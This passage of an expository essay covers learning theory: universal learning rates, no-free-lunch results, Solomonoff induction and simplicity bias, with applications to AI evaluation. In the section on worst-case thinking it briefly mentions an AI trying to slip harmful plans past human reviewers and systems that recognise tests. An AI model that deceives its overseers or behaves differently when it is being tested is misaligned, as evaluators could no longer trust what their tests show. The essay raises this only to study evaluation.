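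The company can at least discover the problem, because a test set drawn from the same mail would show the 20% error. But the theorem doesn't guarantee beforehand that the class is a good one.

An AI evaluator faces a similar choice. If she wants to predict a system's response to each untried input, and allows that any pattern of responses is possible, she is working with the class of all functions and no number of tests will give her a guarantee. To get one, she has to assume, without testing, that some patterns don't occur. Estimating the overall failure rate on one fixed distribution is an easier problem.

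### Guarantees with no deadline

A PAC guarantee covers the worst distribution for each sample size. That distribution may differ from one sample size to the next, which makes learning look harder than it is for anyone who keeps collecting data from a single source.

Suppose all spam comes from one sender, who sends only spam. A filter accepts everything until it sees one message from this sender marked as spam, and rejects the sender's mail from then on. If the sender accounts for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all mail, the filter's expected error after $n$ training emails is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a sender with 10% of the mail, the expected error after 100 emails is under three in a million. The expected error after 100 emails is largest, at 0.37%, when the sender has about 1% of the mail. After 1,000 emails, it is largest, at 0.037%, when the sender has about 0.1%. The worst-case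 error falls only tenfold when the data grows tenfold, although the expected error for any particular sender falls exponentially.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, argue that practitioners observe the learning curve for a fixed distribution. They cite experiments from the early 1990s in which errors fell much faster than PAC theory predicts. They therefore study *universal* rates, which hold for every distribution but with constants that may depend on the distribution. PAC rates are *uniform*, which means the same constants must work for all distributions.

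Without uniformity, some learners succeed on every distribution, given enough data. A learner is *universally consistent* if, for every distribution, its expected risk approaches the lowest achievable risk as the data grows. Stone proved in 1977 that such learners exist. One example is a nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new input the most common label among the $k$ most similar training inputs, where $k$ grows with the amount of data, but more slowly. This doesn't contradict the textbook theorem, because at any given sample size the method still does badly on some distribution. With enough data from that distribution, its risk gets close to the lowest achievable.

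There is no limit to how much data a universally consistent learner may need. Bousquet and colleagues credit Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996) with the proof that no learner has a guaranteed rate at which its error falls on every distribution. For any learner and any rate $R(n)$ that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution, with a noise-free target, on which the learner's expected error is at least $R(n)$ at infinitely many sample sizes. The rate $R(n) = 1/\ln \ln n$, for example, is still about 0.33 at a billion examples and reaches 0.1 only when $n$ has more than 9,500 digits. Someone who knows only that her learner is universally consistent therefore can't say whether a billion examples are enough.

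Bousquet and colleagues studied the case where some rule in the class has an error of zero, or as close to zero as we like. They proved that every class with at least three rules then has one of only three optimal universal rates: exponential, linear or arbitrarily slow.

Every finite class of rules has an exponential rate. On a fixed distribution, the most accurate imperfect rule errs on some fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, so the chance that any imperfect rule fits all $n$ examples is at most the number of rules times $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Thresholds on the real line have a linear rate, with an error proportional to $1/n$. The learner can only narrow the true threshold to the gap between the nearest examples on either side, and with evenly spread scores this gap shrinks like $1/n$. If the scores and thresholds are whole numbers, the gap eventually closes, and the rate is exponential. Arbitrarily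 slow rates are unavoidable for the class of all measurable functions, which includes any rule used in practice.

These rates have surprisingly little to do with VC dimension. Bousquet and colleagues construct a class with infinite VC dimension and an exponential rate. In an email version of their example, sender number $k$ has $k$ different messages, and all spam comes from one unknown sender, some or all of whose messages are spam. The class shatters every sender's set of messages, and these sets can be arbitrarily large, so the class isn't PAC learnable. But a filter can accept everything until the first piece of spam reveals the sender, and then only finitely many possibilities remain. On any fixed distribution, its expected error therefore falls exponentially with the number of training examples, as it would for a finite class.

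Worst-case theory also misses differences between learners. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) means returning any rule in the class with the fewest training errors. In PAC theory, if a class is learnable, every ERM learner succeeds on it. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, found that ERM has four possible universal rates (exponential, linear, $\log(n)/n$ and arbitrarily slow) on the classes it can learn, and that it can be far slower than the best learner. In one of their examples, sender $i$ has $2^i$ messages, and every rule in the class marks at least half of one sender's messages as spam. If nothing is spam, an ERM learner still has to return one of these rules. If it chooses badly, it returns a rule that marks many unseen messages from a busy sender as spam, and its error can fall arbitrarily slowly. A better learner achieves an exponential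 rate on the same class.

All of this assumes that the class contains a perfect rule or rules arbitrarily close to perfect. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) drops that assumption, measures error against the best the class can do, and again finds exactly three possible rates for infinite classes. In the same setting, *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) shows that ERM's excess error shrinks exponentially for finite classes, faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ for infinite classes with finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slowly for the rest.

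A small change in assumptions can take a learner's guaranteed rate of improvement from almost exponential to arbitrarily slow. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) treats a language as a set of strings. A learner sees strings drawn from an unknown source and picks, from a known infinite list of languages, one that covers as much of the source as possible. If some language on the list achieves the best coverage, a learner can close the gap to it almost exponentially fast. If the languages approach a best coverage that none of them reaches, the rate is arbitrarily slow for some lists. A user may have no way of knowing which case applies.

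### When the worst case is worth planning for

In the comments on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an Alignment Forum post, one commenter wrote that no-free-lunch theorems usually make machine learning problems impossible under worst-case assumptions. David Dalrymple, an alignment researcher, replied that the theorems make such problems too easy, because brute-force search is already worst-case optimal.

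To see his point, suppose a prize is in one of a million boxes. Whatever order we open them in, the prize may be in the last one, so every method that never reopens a box has the same worst case. Opening the boxes in numerical order is therefore worst-case optimal, and no clever method can improve on its worst case. In classification, tossing a coin is also worst-case optimal. The averaging theorem implies that no learner can guarantee an off-training-set error below 1/2 on every target, and a coin achieves exactly 1/2 in expectation on each. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report the criticism that weighting targets equally is really a worst-case assumption. This result makes the criticism precise, because under equal weights the best achievable average error is no lower than the best achievable worst-case error.

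The other commenter answered that people want an acceptable solution, and the minimax solution is usually unacceptably bad. Dalrymple agreed that although the worst case is usually easier to optimise for, acceptable performance is harder to reach in the worst case than on average, and in machine learning it is typically impossible, so the two disagreed less than it first appeared. "Worst-case optimal" means little when every target is allowed. It becomes informative once the set of targets is small enough for the guaranteed performance to be good, as with the million filters, but the guarantee then applies only if the true target is in the set.

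The clearest reason to use a worst-case standard is that an opponent may be looking for failures. A spammer who studies a filter will send exactly the messages it misses, so their rarity among all possible emails offers little protection. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives the example of ten people looking for hidden problems in plans proposed by an AI that is trying to get a harmful one past them. Evaluators who test a system that can recognise tests may be in a similar position. The post contrasts such an opponent with a training process that might produce a harmful system without aiming to. In that case, the proportion of safe systems matters. If half of the systems that training could find were safe, we would have about an even chance of getting a safe one.

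Another reason to assume the worst case is that a method that works there also works in every easier case. Cryptographers, for example, assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though usually nobody is listening. This is a good strategy when such a method exists, as it does for private communication. The theorems show that none exists for prediction with no restriction on targets.

Low regret is often a more realistic aim. Another commenter on the post said that good worst-case predictions are impossible but that low worst-case regret is a sensible goal. The guarantee for classes of finite VC dimension bounds regret relative to the best rule in the class, so it too is worth little when every rule in the class is poor.

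A method can also make statistical assumptions about some parts of a problem and plan for the worst in the rest. The commenter who had called worst-case problems impossible had published such a method. He said that its statistical assumptions weren't reasonable and that it was too brittle in practice.

Even the ordinary PAC guarantee is a mixture of this sort. It holds for every distribution but not for every sample, which is why it allows a small chance of failure. It also assumes i.i.d. data, so the company's 360 emails support a guarantee about mail from the same source, whatever that source is like, but not about the mail that arrives once the Lisbon office opens.

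## The search for a universal predictor

A guarantee of low regret is of little use when every competitor predicts poorly, so it helps to compete against as many predictors as possible. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed competing against every predictor a computer can run. His method, now called *Solomonoff induction*, still needs a prior, but its supporters hope the same prior can work for every problem.

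The predictor receives a sequence of bits, one at a time. Before each bit, it outputs a probability that the bit will be 1. This setup covers many kinds of data, because computers already store emails, images and stock prices as bits.

### Programs as hypotheses

In Solomonoff induction, each hypothesis is a computer program that prints bits, possibly using random numbers. A program that is $\ell$ bits long starts with the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, the predictor multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to the data. Its forecast is the average of the programs' forecasts, weighted by these updated weights.

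Suppose there are only four programs, with invented lengths, and the first four bits are 0000.

| Program | Length in bits | Starting weight | Probability it gave to 0000 | Weight after 0000 | Its probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always print 0 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 64/256 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin for each bit | 3 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 2/256 | 1/2 |
| Alternate 0 and 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | none |
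| Print four 0s, then only 1s | 8 | 1/256 | 1 | 1/256 | 0 |

The remaining weights add up to 67/256, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is $(64 + 1)/67$, or 97%. If the next bit is 1 instead, "always print 0" is ruled out. The coin and the last program then have equal weights, and the predictor gives another 1 a probability of 75%.

Solomonoff's method does the same with all possible programs. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, offers a rough picture of the resulting prior. Imagine feeding random bits, as a program, to a *universal* computer, meaning one that can imitate any other computer. The prior probability of a string $x$ is the chance that the output starts with $x$:

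$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum runs over the programs $p$ that make the computer print something starting with $x$, leaving out any that only add unused bits to a shorter program. The predictor's probability for a 1 after $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$, where $x1$ is $x$ followed by a 1.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. Short programs contribute most to the sum, so simple strings get a high prior probability. Supporters see this as a formal version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations.

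No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Someone who has found a 500-bit program that outputs a string may still have shorter candidates running, and there is no general method for telling whether a running program will ever finish. A search with a time limit therefore gives only an upper bound on the string's complexity.

### A bound for every computable source

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that a mixture of this kind has low regret. He uses the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. In base 2, a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of two. If a competitor has weight $w$ in the mixture, the mixture's probability for any sequence is at least $w$ times the competitor's, because that product is one of the terms summed in the mixture.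 The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds the competitor's by at most $\log_2(1/w)$.

The mixture's total loss exceeds that of a competitor with a 100-bit program by at most 100 bits, however long the sequence is and whatever produced it. If a 100-bit program prints the sequence exactly, the program has no loss, so the mixture loses at most 100 bits in total. The mixture loses at least one bit whenever it gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this happens at most 100 times.

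There is a similar bound when the bits come from a random source $\mu$ whose probabilities a computer can work out. Let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program that does so, and let $M_t$ and $\mu_t$ be the probabilities that the predictor and the source give to a 1 in round $t$. By a standard inequality, the expected extra log loss in a round is at least $2/\ln 2$ times the squared difference between these two probabilities. Adding up the rounds gives

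$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(M_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \leq \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu).$$

For a source of 100 bits, the right-hand side is $0.347 \times 100$, or about 35 for the whole infinite sequence. An error of 0.1 in the probability adds 0.01 to the sum, so the predictor can be that far off in at most about 3,500 rounds on average, though the bound doesn't restrict when those rounds occur.

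This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. A patternless sequence of $n$ bits has a complexity of about $n$, so the bound on its total squared error is about $0.35n$. Always predicting 50% gives a total squared error of only $0.25n$. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions than this for patternless sequences, which are almost all the sequences in Wolpert's average.

The squared-error bound assumes that the source is computable. Sterkenburg calls this a restriction, though a very general one, and thinks it is hard to say whether it holds in nature. The regret bound does not need this assumption, because it requires only the competing predictors to be computable. If people can only use computable predictors, a mixture of all of them does almost as well as any method anyone could use. Sterkenburg compares this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction.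 Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show induction will succeed, and tried to show that it succeeds if any method does.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The mixture of all computable predictors isn't itself computable. This follows from an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time. If the predictor assigns a probability of 1/2 or more to the next bit being 1, we write a 0, and otherwise we write a 1. We then give the predictor that bit as input and repeat.

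The table does this for Laplace's rule of succession, a classic predictor that assigns probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ to the next bit being 1 after $n$ bits, $k$ of which were 1s.

| Bits so far | Predicted probability of a 1 | Bit we write | Probability the predictor gave to that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
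| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

The resulting sequence alternates between 0 and 1. Laplace's rule never detects this pattern because it uses only the count of 1s, not their order. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but the same recipe then produces a different sequence that defeats it.

Since the predictor is computable, a program can follow the recipe and print the sequence. The predictor loses at least one bit in every round, while a predictor that runs this program loses nothing. Every computable predictor therefore has unbounded regret against some other computable predictor. The mixture has bounded regret against each of them, so it can't be computable.

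Solomonoff's full method is an attempt to get around this conflict. No program can list exactly those programs that always give an answer, because some programs run forever without printing another bit. Solomonoff, and Leonid Levin, who made the theory rigorous around 1970, included programs that may do this. Every program is then a candidate, so the candidates are easy to list. A computer can also approximate the mixture's probability for a string from below, by running increasing numbers of programs for increasing lengths of time and adding up the weights of those that print the string.

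But a prediction is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$. The numerator and denominator both rise as the approximation improves, so the ratio can move either way, and nobody can tell how close it is to its final value. Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate the predictions from below. Suppose one could. We write 1s until the approximation shows that the predictor gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, then write a 0 and start again. Each run of 1s ends, because a universal predictor must eventually give another 1 a probability above 1/2 if the run continues. This procedure produces a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, and the predictor gives each of them a probability below 1/2. So it never learns the sequence, although a universal predictor must learn every computable one.

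We could stop the approximation after a fixed time and use the current value, but that makes the predictor computable, so Putnam's recipe defeats it again. Sterkenburg also shows that the conflict returns if we accept even less computable predictors as legitimate methods. He concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Supporters of Solomonoff induction usually answer this objection with the *invariance theorem*. A universal computer can run an interpreter for any other computer's language, so changing the computer changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant, roughly the length of the interpreter. But the constant can be large. An interpreter of 10,000 bits can raise the bound on the squared error by almost 3,500. And for any given string, someone can choose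 a second computer that makes the difference in complexity as large as they like.

Neth considers a sequence that starts with ten 0s. In Python, a program that prints 0 forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then only 1s. On a computer he calls "gruesome", after Goodman's grue, the second program is shorter. The two computers lead to different predictions for the eleventh bit, and the theory gives no reason to prefer the natural one. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* reports a result by Leike and Hutter that makes the problem worse, because it shows that for any fixed length, universal priors can distribute their probability over the sequences of that length in any way.

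The usual reply is that the differences disappear with enough data. All universal priors give probability zero to the same events, so by a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962, their forecasts for the same sequence almost surely converge as the observed sequence gets longer. Critics also complain that nobody can compute the prior, and supporters reply that we can use a computable approximation.

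Neth's dilemma is that these replies don't work together. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then the convergence theorem doesn't apply to them. For example, suppose one prior models the bits as tosses of a fair coin and another gives probability 100% to the sequence of all 0s. If every bit is in fact 0, the first prior will always give the next 0 a probability of 50%, and the second will always give it 100%. (Neither is a serious approximation of Solomonoff's prior, but both are computable.) Requiring all approximations to rule out the same sequences would mean assuming that certain computable patterns never occur, and the universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

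Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior, which counts against the view that the agent's real prior is the incomputable one and the approximation is just a tool for reporting it. He shows only that nothing guarantees that sensible approximations will agree, so they may still usually agree in practice. Even guaranteed convergence wouldn't determine what we should predict after ten 0s.

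### Belot's stronger no-free-lunch results

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results that apply to every method of predicting bits, computable or not. In the simplest version, the method guesses 0 or 1 each time, and it succeeds on a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Every method succeeds on only *countably* many sequences (we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on) and fails on uncountably many.

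If a method succeeds on a sequence, then after some finite beginning all its guesses are correct, so the method and that beginning determine the rest of the sequence. Each finite beginning therefore leads to at most one success. There are only countably many finite beginnings, so a method can succeed on only countably many sequences.

Belot also considers a looser standard that allows errors forever, as long as their share of all guesses shrinks to zero. Every method meets this standard on uncountably many sequences, but these sequences still form a *meagre* set, which is small in a topological sense. In a game that illustrates this, two players build a sequence by taking turns adding blocks of bits, and one of them wants the method to fail. On each of her turns, she adds bits that the method guesses wrongly until it has been wrong on at least half of all bits so far. The share of errors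 then can't shrink to zero, whatever the other player does. Belot proves similar results for methods that give probabilities, and for computable methods tested only on computable sequences.

The choice of method matters too. A method that reverses every guess of another fails on every sequence where the other succeeds. There is also no best method, because for every method, another succeeds on all the same sequences and some more.

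These results don't require weighting the targets, so they avoid the objection that Wolpert's equal weights describe a world without patterns. But a meagre set can still be probable. Every probability distribution over infinite sequences gives probability 1 to some meagre set, a fact Belot uses in one of his proofs. For example, the sequences in which the share of 1s approaches one half form a meagre set, but a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. A method that succeeds only on a meagre set may therefore succeed on everything our world produces. The results show that success depends on which sequences occur, but not how often to expect failure.

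### Simplicity relative to available information

Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland accept that simplicity has no absolute measure. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (September 2026), they propose measuring it relative to the information a learner already has. They build on Schurz's idea that a predictor only needs to keep up with methods accessible to us, even if a clairvoyant would do better.

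What is accessible can be represented using a universal computer that can look things up in a store of background information $q$, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. A piece of information is accessible if a short string is enough to retrieve it. For someone without any background information, the shortest way to specify *Hamlet* is probably a compressed copy of the text. With an internet connection, a one-line download command is enough. Similarly, if $q$ contains a Python interpreter, a program only has to point to it.

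Let $M^q$ be Solomonoff's predictor with access to $q$, and let $L$ be the total log loss on the data $x$. For any competitor $\nu_p$ with the program $p$,

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\nu_p, x) \leq I^q(p:x) + c, \qquad I^q(p:x) = \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}.$$

$M^{p,q}$ also has access to the competitor's program, so $I^q(p:x)$ measures how much that program would help predict the data. The constant $c$ depends only on the reference computer. A competitor can therefore beat $M^q$ by a wide margin only if its program contains information about the data that isn't in $q$.

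Suppose the data are the results of next year's 1,000 closest football matches, coded as wins and losses that nobody can foresee. A program that already contains the results would beat $M^q$ by about 1,000 bits. The bound allows this because the program contains 1,000 bits of information about the data, but nobody can write such a program this year. A program that contains 1,000 coin tosses is just as long but almost certainly contains hardly any information about the matches, so its advantage can't be much more than $c$. A bound based on the length of the competitor's program would have allowed an advantage of about 1,000 bits in both cases.

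Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that if a process writes a predictor using $q$, random numbers, and a few bits of new code, the predictor's expected information about the data is at most the length of the new code plus a constant. An engineer who tries random designs will therefore gain almost nothing over $M^q$ on average.

This improves on the older theory because the arbitrary choice of a language becomes mostly a choice of $q$, which is at least a fact about the learner's situation. The bound also holds for every data sequence, without assuming that the world is simple or computable. But Ebtekar and colleagues give up the claim that $M^q$ will predict well, and claim only that no realistic alternative will do much better.

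That claim rests on the assumptions that engineers are physical systems whose behaviour a computer could in principle reproduce, and that $q$ includes everything the engineers know. If an engineer knows something that isn't in $q$, she may be able to build a better predictor. The bound is also limited to log loss. If the predictor has to choose 0 or 1 and we count its mistakes, Putnam's recipe yields a sequence on which it is wrong every time. Either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time on that sequence, so the predictor's regret is at least half the number of bits. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, because constructing it requires the incomputable predictor itself. Still, many practical decisions, such as whether to release a system, require a yes-or-no choice.

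A further difficulty arises when conditions change. Suppose the predictor has seen $n$ zeros and a new episode begins. If it treats everything as one long sequence, its probability that the next bit is 1 falls towards zero as $n$ grows. If it instead restarts, putting the zeros into $q$ and aiming for a low loss on the new episode alone, its probability for a 1 stays above some fixed positive level, however large $n$ is. Both procedures use the same data, and the regret bound holds for both. An evaluator who has seen $n$ safe responses in tests must likewise choose whether to treat deployment as a continuation of the tests or as a new episode, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

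### Do frontier systems approximate it?

Ebtekar and colleagues write that there is preliminary evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate $M^q$. Some of it concerns neural networks' bias towards simple functions. They add that language models that write out their reasoning are getting closer to being able to carry out any computation. They also cite Grau-Moya and colleagues, who trained a network to approximate Solomonoff induction on data from random programs with a time limit. That experiment shows that training can target Solomonoff induction directly, but frontier models learn mostly from other data. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether networks favour all short programs or only those that small networks can express.

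Sterkenburg had objected to claims of this kind some months earlier. He points out that for any computable predictor, we can choose a universal computer and a set of finite limits under which that predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. The claim is therefore not very informative until someone specifies the computer and a measure of closeness. He also argues that an approximation loses what made Solomonoff's predictor attractive, the ability to learn every computable sequence, which no computable predictor has. He thinks it is more useful to ask what inductive bias a learner has and where that bias is appropriate.

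The new account doesn't remove this objection, because $M^q$ has unlimited computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that runs all programs in parallel and gives each $n$-bit prefix a $2^{-n}$ share of the time. It competes well with short, fast programs, but a 100-bit program gets about one part in $10^{30}$ of the time. Real systems must find good predictors another way, and the theorem doesn't cover how well they do it.

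The claim is also hard to test. Researchers can find better approximations of $M^q$ by searching longer, and these may show that a particular model falls short of the ideal. But they have no general way to show that a model is close to it, because a longer search might always find a program that predicts the data better.

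## Priors: why learning works in practice and what justifies it

Neural networks predict well on many tasks, whether or not they approximate Solomonoff's predictor. Why they succeed is a factual question about the networks and the problems people give them, and answering it may not justify expecting the success to continue. For example, bread nourishes people because of its chemistry, but someone who learned that chemistry from past loaves still faces Hume's question of what justifies expecting the next loaf to be like them.

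### The Occam bound

The guarantee for a list of a million spam filters was equally tight for every filter. With a prior over the filters, we can make it tighter for some and looser for others.

Suppose we fix one filter before seeing any data and then count its errors on $n$ independent emails. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error rate exceeds the observed rate by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Now give each rule $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$, with weights that add up to at most 1, and allow that rule a failure chance of $\delta P(h)$. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} = \delta P(h)$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin for $h$. The failure chances add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every rule satisfies

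$$R(h) \leq \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $R(h)$ is the true error rate and $\hat{R}(h)$ is the error rate on the training data. If a rule's weight halves with each extra bit in its description, short rules get the smallest margins, so the result is often called the *Occam bound*.

A filter with a 1,000-bit description has weight $2^{-1000}$, so $\ln(1/P(h))$ is about 693. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3, and 100,000 training emails give a margin of $\sqrt{696/200{,}000} = 0.059$, or about 6 percentage points. If the filter errs on 2% of the training emails, we can be 95% confident that it errs on less than 8% of all mail from the same source. A filter that stores the 100,000 labels needs about 100,000 bits. Its training error is zero but its margin is 59 points, so the bound only limits its error rate to about 59%, which is worse than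 the 50% expected from a coin toss.

The proof requires only that the prior's weights add up to at most 1 and that someone fixed the prior before seeing the data, so the bound holds even for silly priors. A company could give half the weight to a filter that marks an email as spam when the sender's name has an even number of letters. That filter's margin would be only 0.4 points, but it would probably get about half of the training emails wrong, so the upper bound on its true error would be about 50%. A good filter might get so little weight under this prior that its margin exceeds 50 points.

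The bound is useful only if some rule that fits the data had a reasonably high prior weight. When every target counts equally, this almost never happens. If coin tosses decide the labels of 100,000 emails, the chance that any rule of at most 1,000 bits fits them all is below $2^{-98{,}000}$. The factual question is why real learners do find rules with short descriptions that fit their data.

The same formula shows why choosing among many learners is cheap. Suppose a company compares 1,000 finished filters on 10,000 held-out emails and gives them equal weights. The margin for each is 2.2 points, and for a million filters it is only 2.9. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that this low cost explains why researchers have overfitted popular benchmarks less than one might fear. (The calculation assumes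 that nobody designed the filters by looking at the held-out emails.)

### Simple data and simple networks

Goldblum and colleagues think learning works because real problems and neural networks share a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity. Their evidence about the problems comes from compression. If a model assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, a standard coding method can store that label in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Suppose a spam filter is 97% confident in each of its answers and is right 97% of the time. Each label then takes 0.19 bits on average, so the labels of 100,000 emails take about 19,400 bits. Adding a 1,000-bit description of the filter brings the total to 20,400 bits, compared with 100,000 for a plain list. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much, since the chance of saving $k$ bits or more is at most $2^{1-k}$.

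Goldblum and colleagues did this with trained networks. They took tables from a public collection and compressed the labels of most of them to well below the size of a plain list. They also compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs, and could rule out with extreme confidence that the labels were uniformly random. Ruling this out doesn't show much, though, because people tend to publish datasets in which they expect to find a pattern, and Wolpert claimed that non-randomness alone doesn't favour any particular learner.

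Convolutional networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are usually related. In another experiment, which bears more directly on that claim, Goldblum and colleagues used these networks on tables about airline delays and web-page clicks. They turned the tables into images with one pixel for each column, although the columns have no natural neighbours. Occam-type bounds still accounted for most of the networks' accuracy, so a bias that engineers built for photographs was also useful on very different data.

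They also tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on sequences of numbers. They defined a small language of arithmetic expressions so that they could measure each sequence's complexity directly. GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to sequences with short expressions, and larger versions had a stronger preference for them. Networks with random parameters and no training also preferred simple continuations. Their preference can't have come from data, so it must come from the network's design and the way engineers choose the starting parameters. But they measured simplicity in a language that people find natural, and the same sequences could rank differently in another language.

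Later theory offers some explanations for this preference. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* cites a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that if we set the parameters of a wide network (one with many units in each layer) at random, we disproportionately often get a function that a much narrower network could compute. A random search that stops at the first network that fits the data is therefore likely to find one of these simpler functions. Jacot (2026) found that, under certain assumptions, a measure of the size of a network's parameters is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. Nobody has shown that ordinary training keeps this measure small.

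Ebtekar and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, as an indication that modern networks favour simple functions. But they describe the evidence on whether complexity bounds explain practical networks as mixed, with meaningful negative results. The existence of some simplicity bias now looks fairly well supported, but it is much less clear how much of the success of large systems it explains.

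One argument for a built-in bias comes from networks trained only on the output of random programs, such as Grau-Moya's. Cowsik and colleagues extended this method in 2026 by letting the program generator evolve along with the network. Such networks do well on inputs they haven't seen. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data can't fully explain this, because by the no-free-lunch counting argument, any behaviour on unseen inputs is consistent with the data. The networks must also have had a suitable bias before training.

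### What a simplicity prior buys

Lattimore and Hutter replaced the no-free-lunch theorem's uniform weighting of targets with Solomonoff's prior, which gives simple targets more weight. They assumed that the learner has seen the labels of all but a fixed number $k$ of the inputs, and proved that if there are enough inputs, some learner has an expected error below 1/2 on the unseen ones.

Their learner predicts 1 for the remaining inputs if every label it has seen is a 1. Otherwise, it always predicts 0 or always predicts 1, whichever has the lower expected error. That error is at most 1/2. The target "always 1" has a short program, so its weight stays above some fixed $\delta$ however many inputs there are. A target with a late exception needs a program that specifies where the exception comes, so its weight shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. After a long run of 1s, "always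 1" is therefore by far the most probable target. The total expected error is then at most $\frac{1}{2}(1-\delta)$ plus a term that vanishes as the number of inputs grows. If $\delta$ were 1%, the bound would approach 49.5%.

Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak". They wanted good performance on every structured problem, so they also studied a learner that always returns the simplest rule consistent with its training data. It needs unlimited computing time, and it also needs suitable training data. In their example, the inputs are the 16 strings from 0000 to 1111, and the label of each is its first bit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, every label is 0. The simplest rule is "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. A coin would have got about four of them right. If coin tosses decide which strings the learner sees, it will very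 probably find the correct rule. (With so few strings the outcome depends on the programming language, but they say this effect disappears for natural languages once there are more than about 1,000.)

So a preference for simplicity can make predictions worse when the examples all come from one side of a boundary. Lattimore and Hutter concede that without good training data, even the best learner probably won't do well under Solomonoff's prior. An evaluator who has tried an AI system only on short conversations is like the learner that saw only strings beginning with 0. If the system behaves differently in long conversations, the simplest generalization from her results will be wrong about all the long ones.

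Wolpert replies that this work doesn't refute his theorems, because it assumes a particular prior and then shows that some learners do better under it. He is right, and Lattimore and Hutter defend their prior on philosophical grounds. Wolpert also mentions an older result of his own, that a particular form of Occam's razor is justified if a learner does better on average as it receives more data. This condition replaces the assumed prior, but it too is an assumption about how the learner matches the world.

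### Learning a bias from past problems

The natural defence of a simplicity bias is that it has worked so far. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a few general kinds of network have replaced many specialised methods, and the trend has continued as engineers build in fewer assumptions about images or language. This record is good evidence that real problems share structure, but using it as the ultimate justification for the bias is circular.

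Ebtekar and colleagues call the formal version of this objection *meta-no-free-lunch*. It is the earlier counting argument with whole problems in place of single inputs. There are $N$ problems, each a function from $n$ inputs to $k$ labels, and the learner has seen the complete solutions to $m$ of them. The remaining problems can be any such functions, which leaves $k^{(N-m)n}$ possibilities, and each candidate for the next problem occurs in exactly $k^{(N-m-1)n}$ of these. Suppose ten hotels each serve the eight kinds of oatmeal, and someone has tasted every kind at eight of the hotels. For the last two hotels there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possibilities. Each of the 256 possible lists for the ninth hotel occurs in 256 of them, even if the first eight hotels had identical lists.

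The no-free-lunch argument also applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each with a fixed function that maps every whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day, all the creatures receive the same number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all survivors give the right answers to those three. If the first generation contained every function equally often, only 1 in 19 survivors will pass a test on a new number, the same fraction as before any selection.

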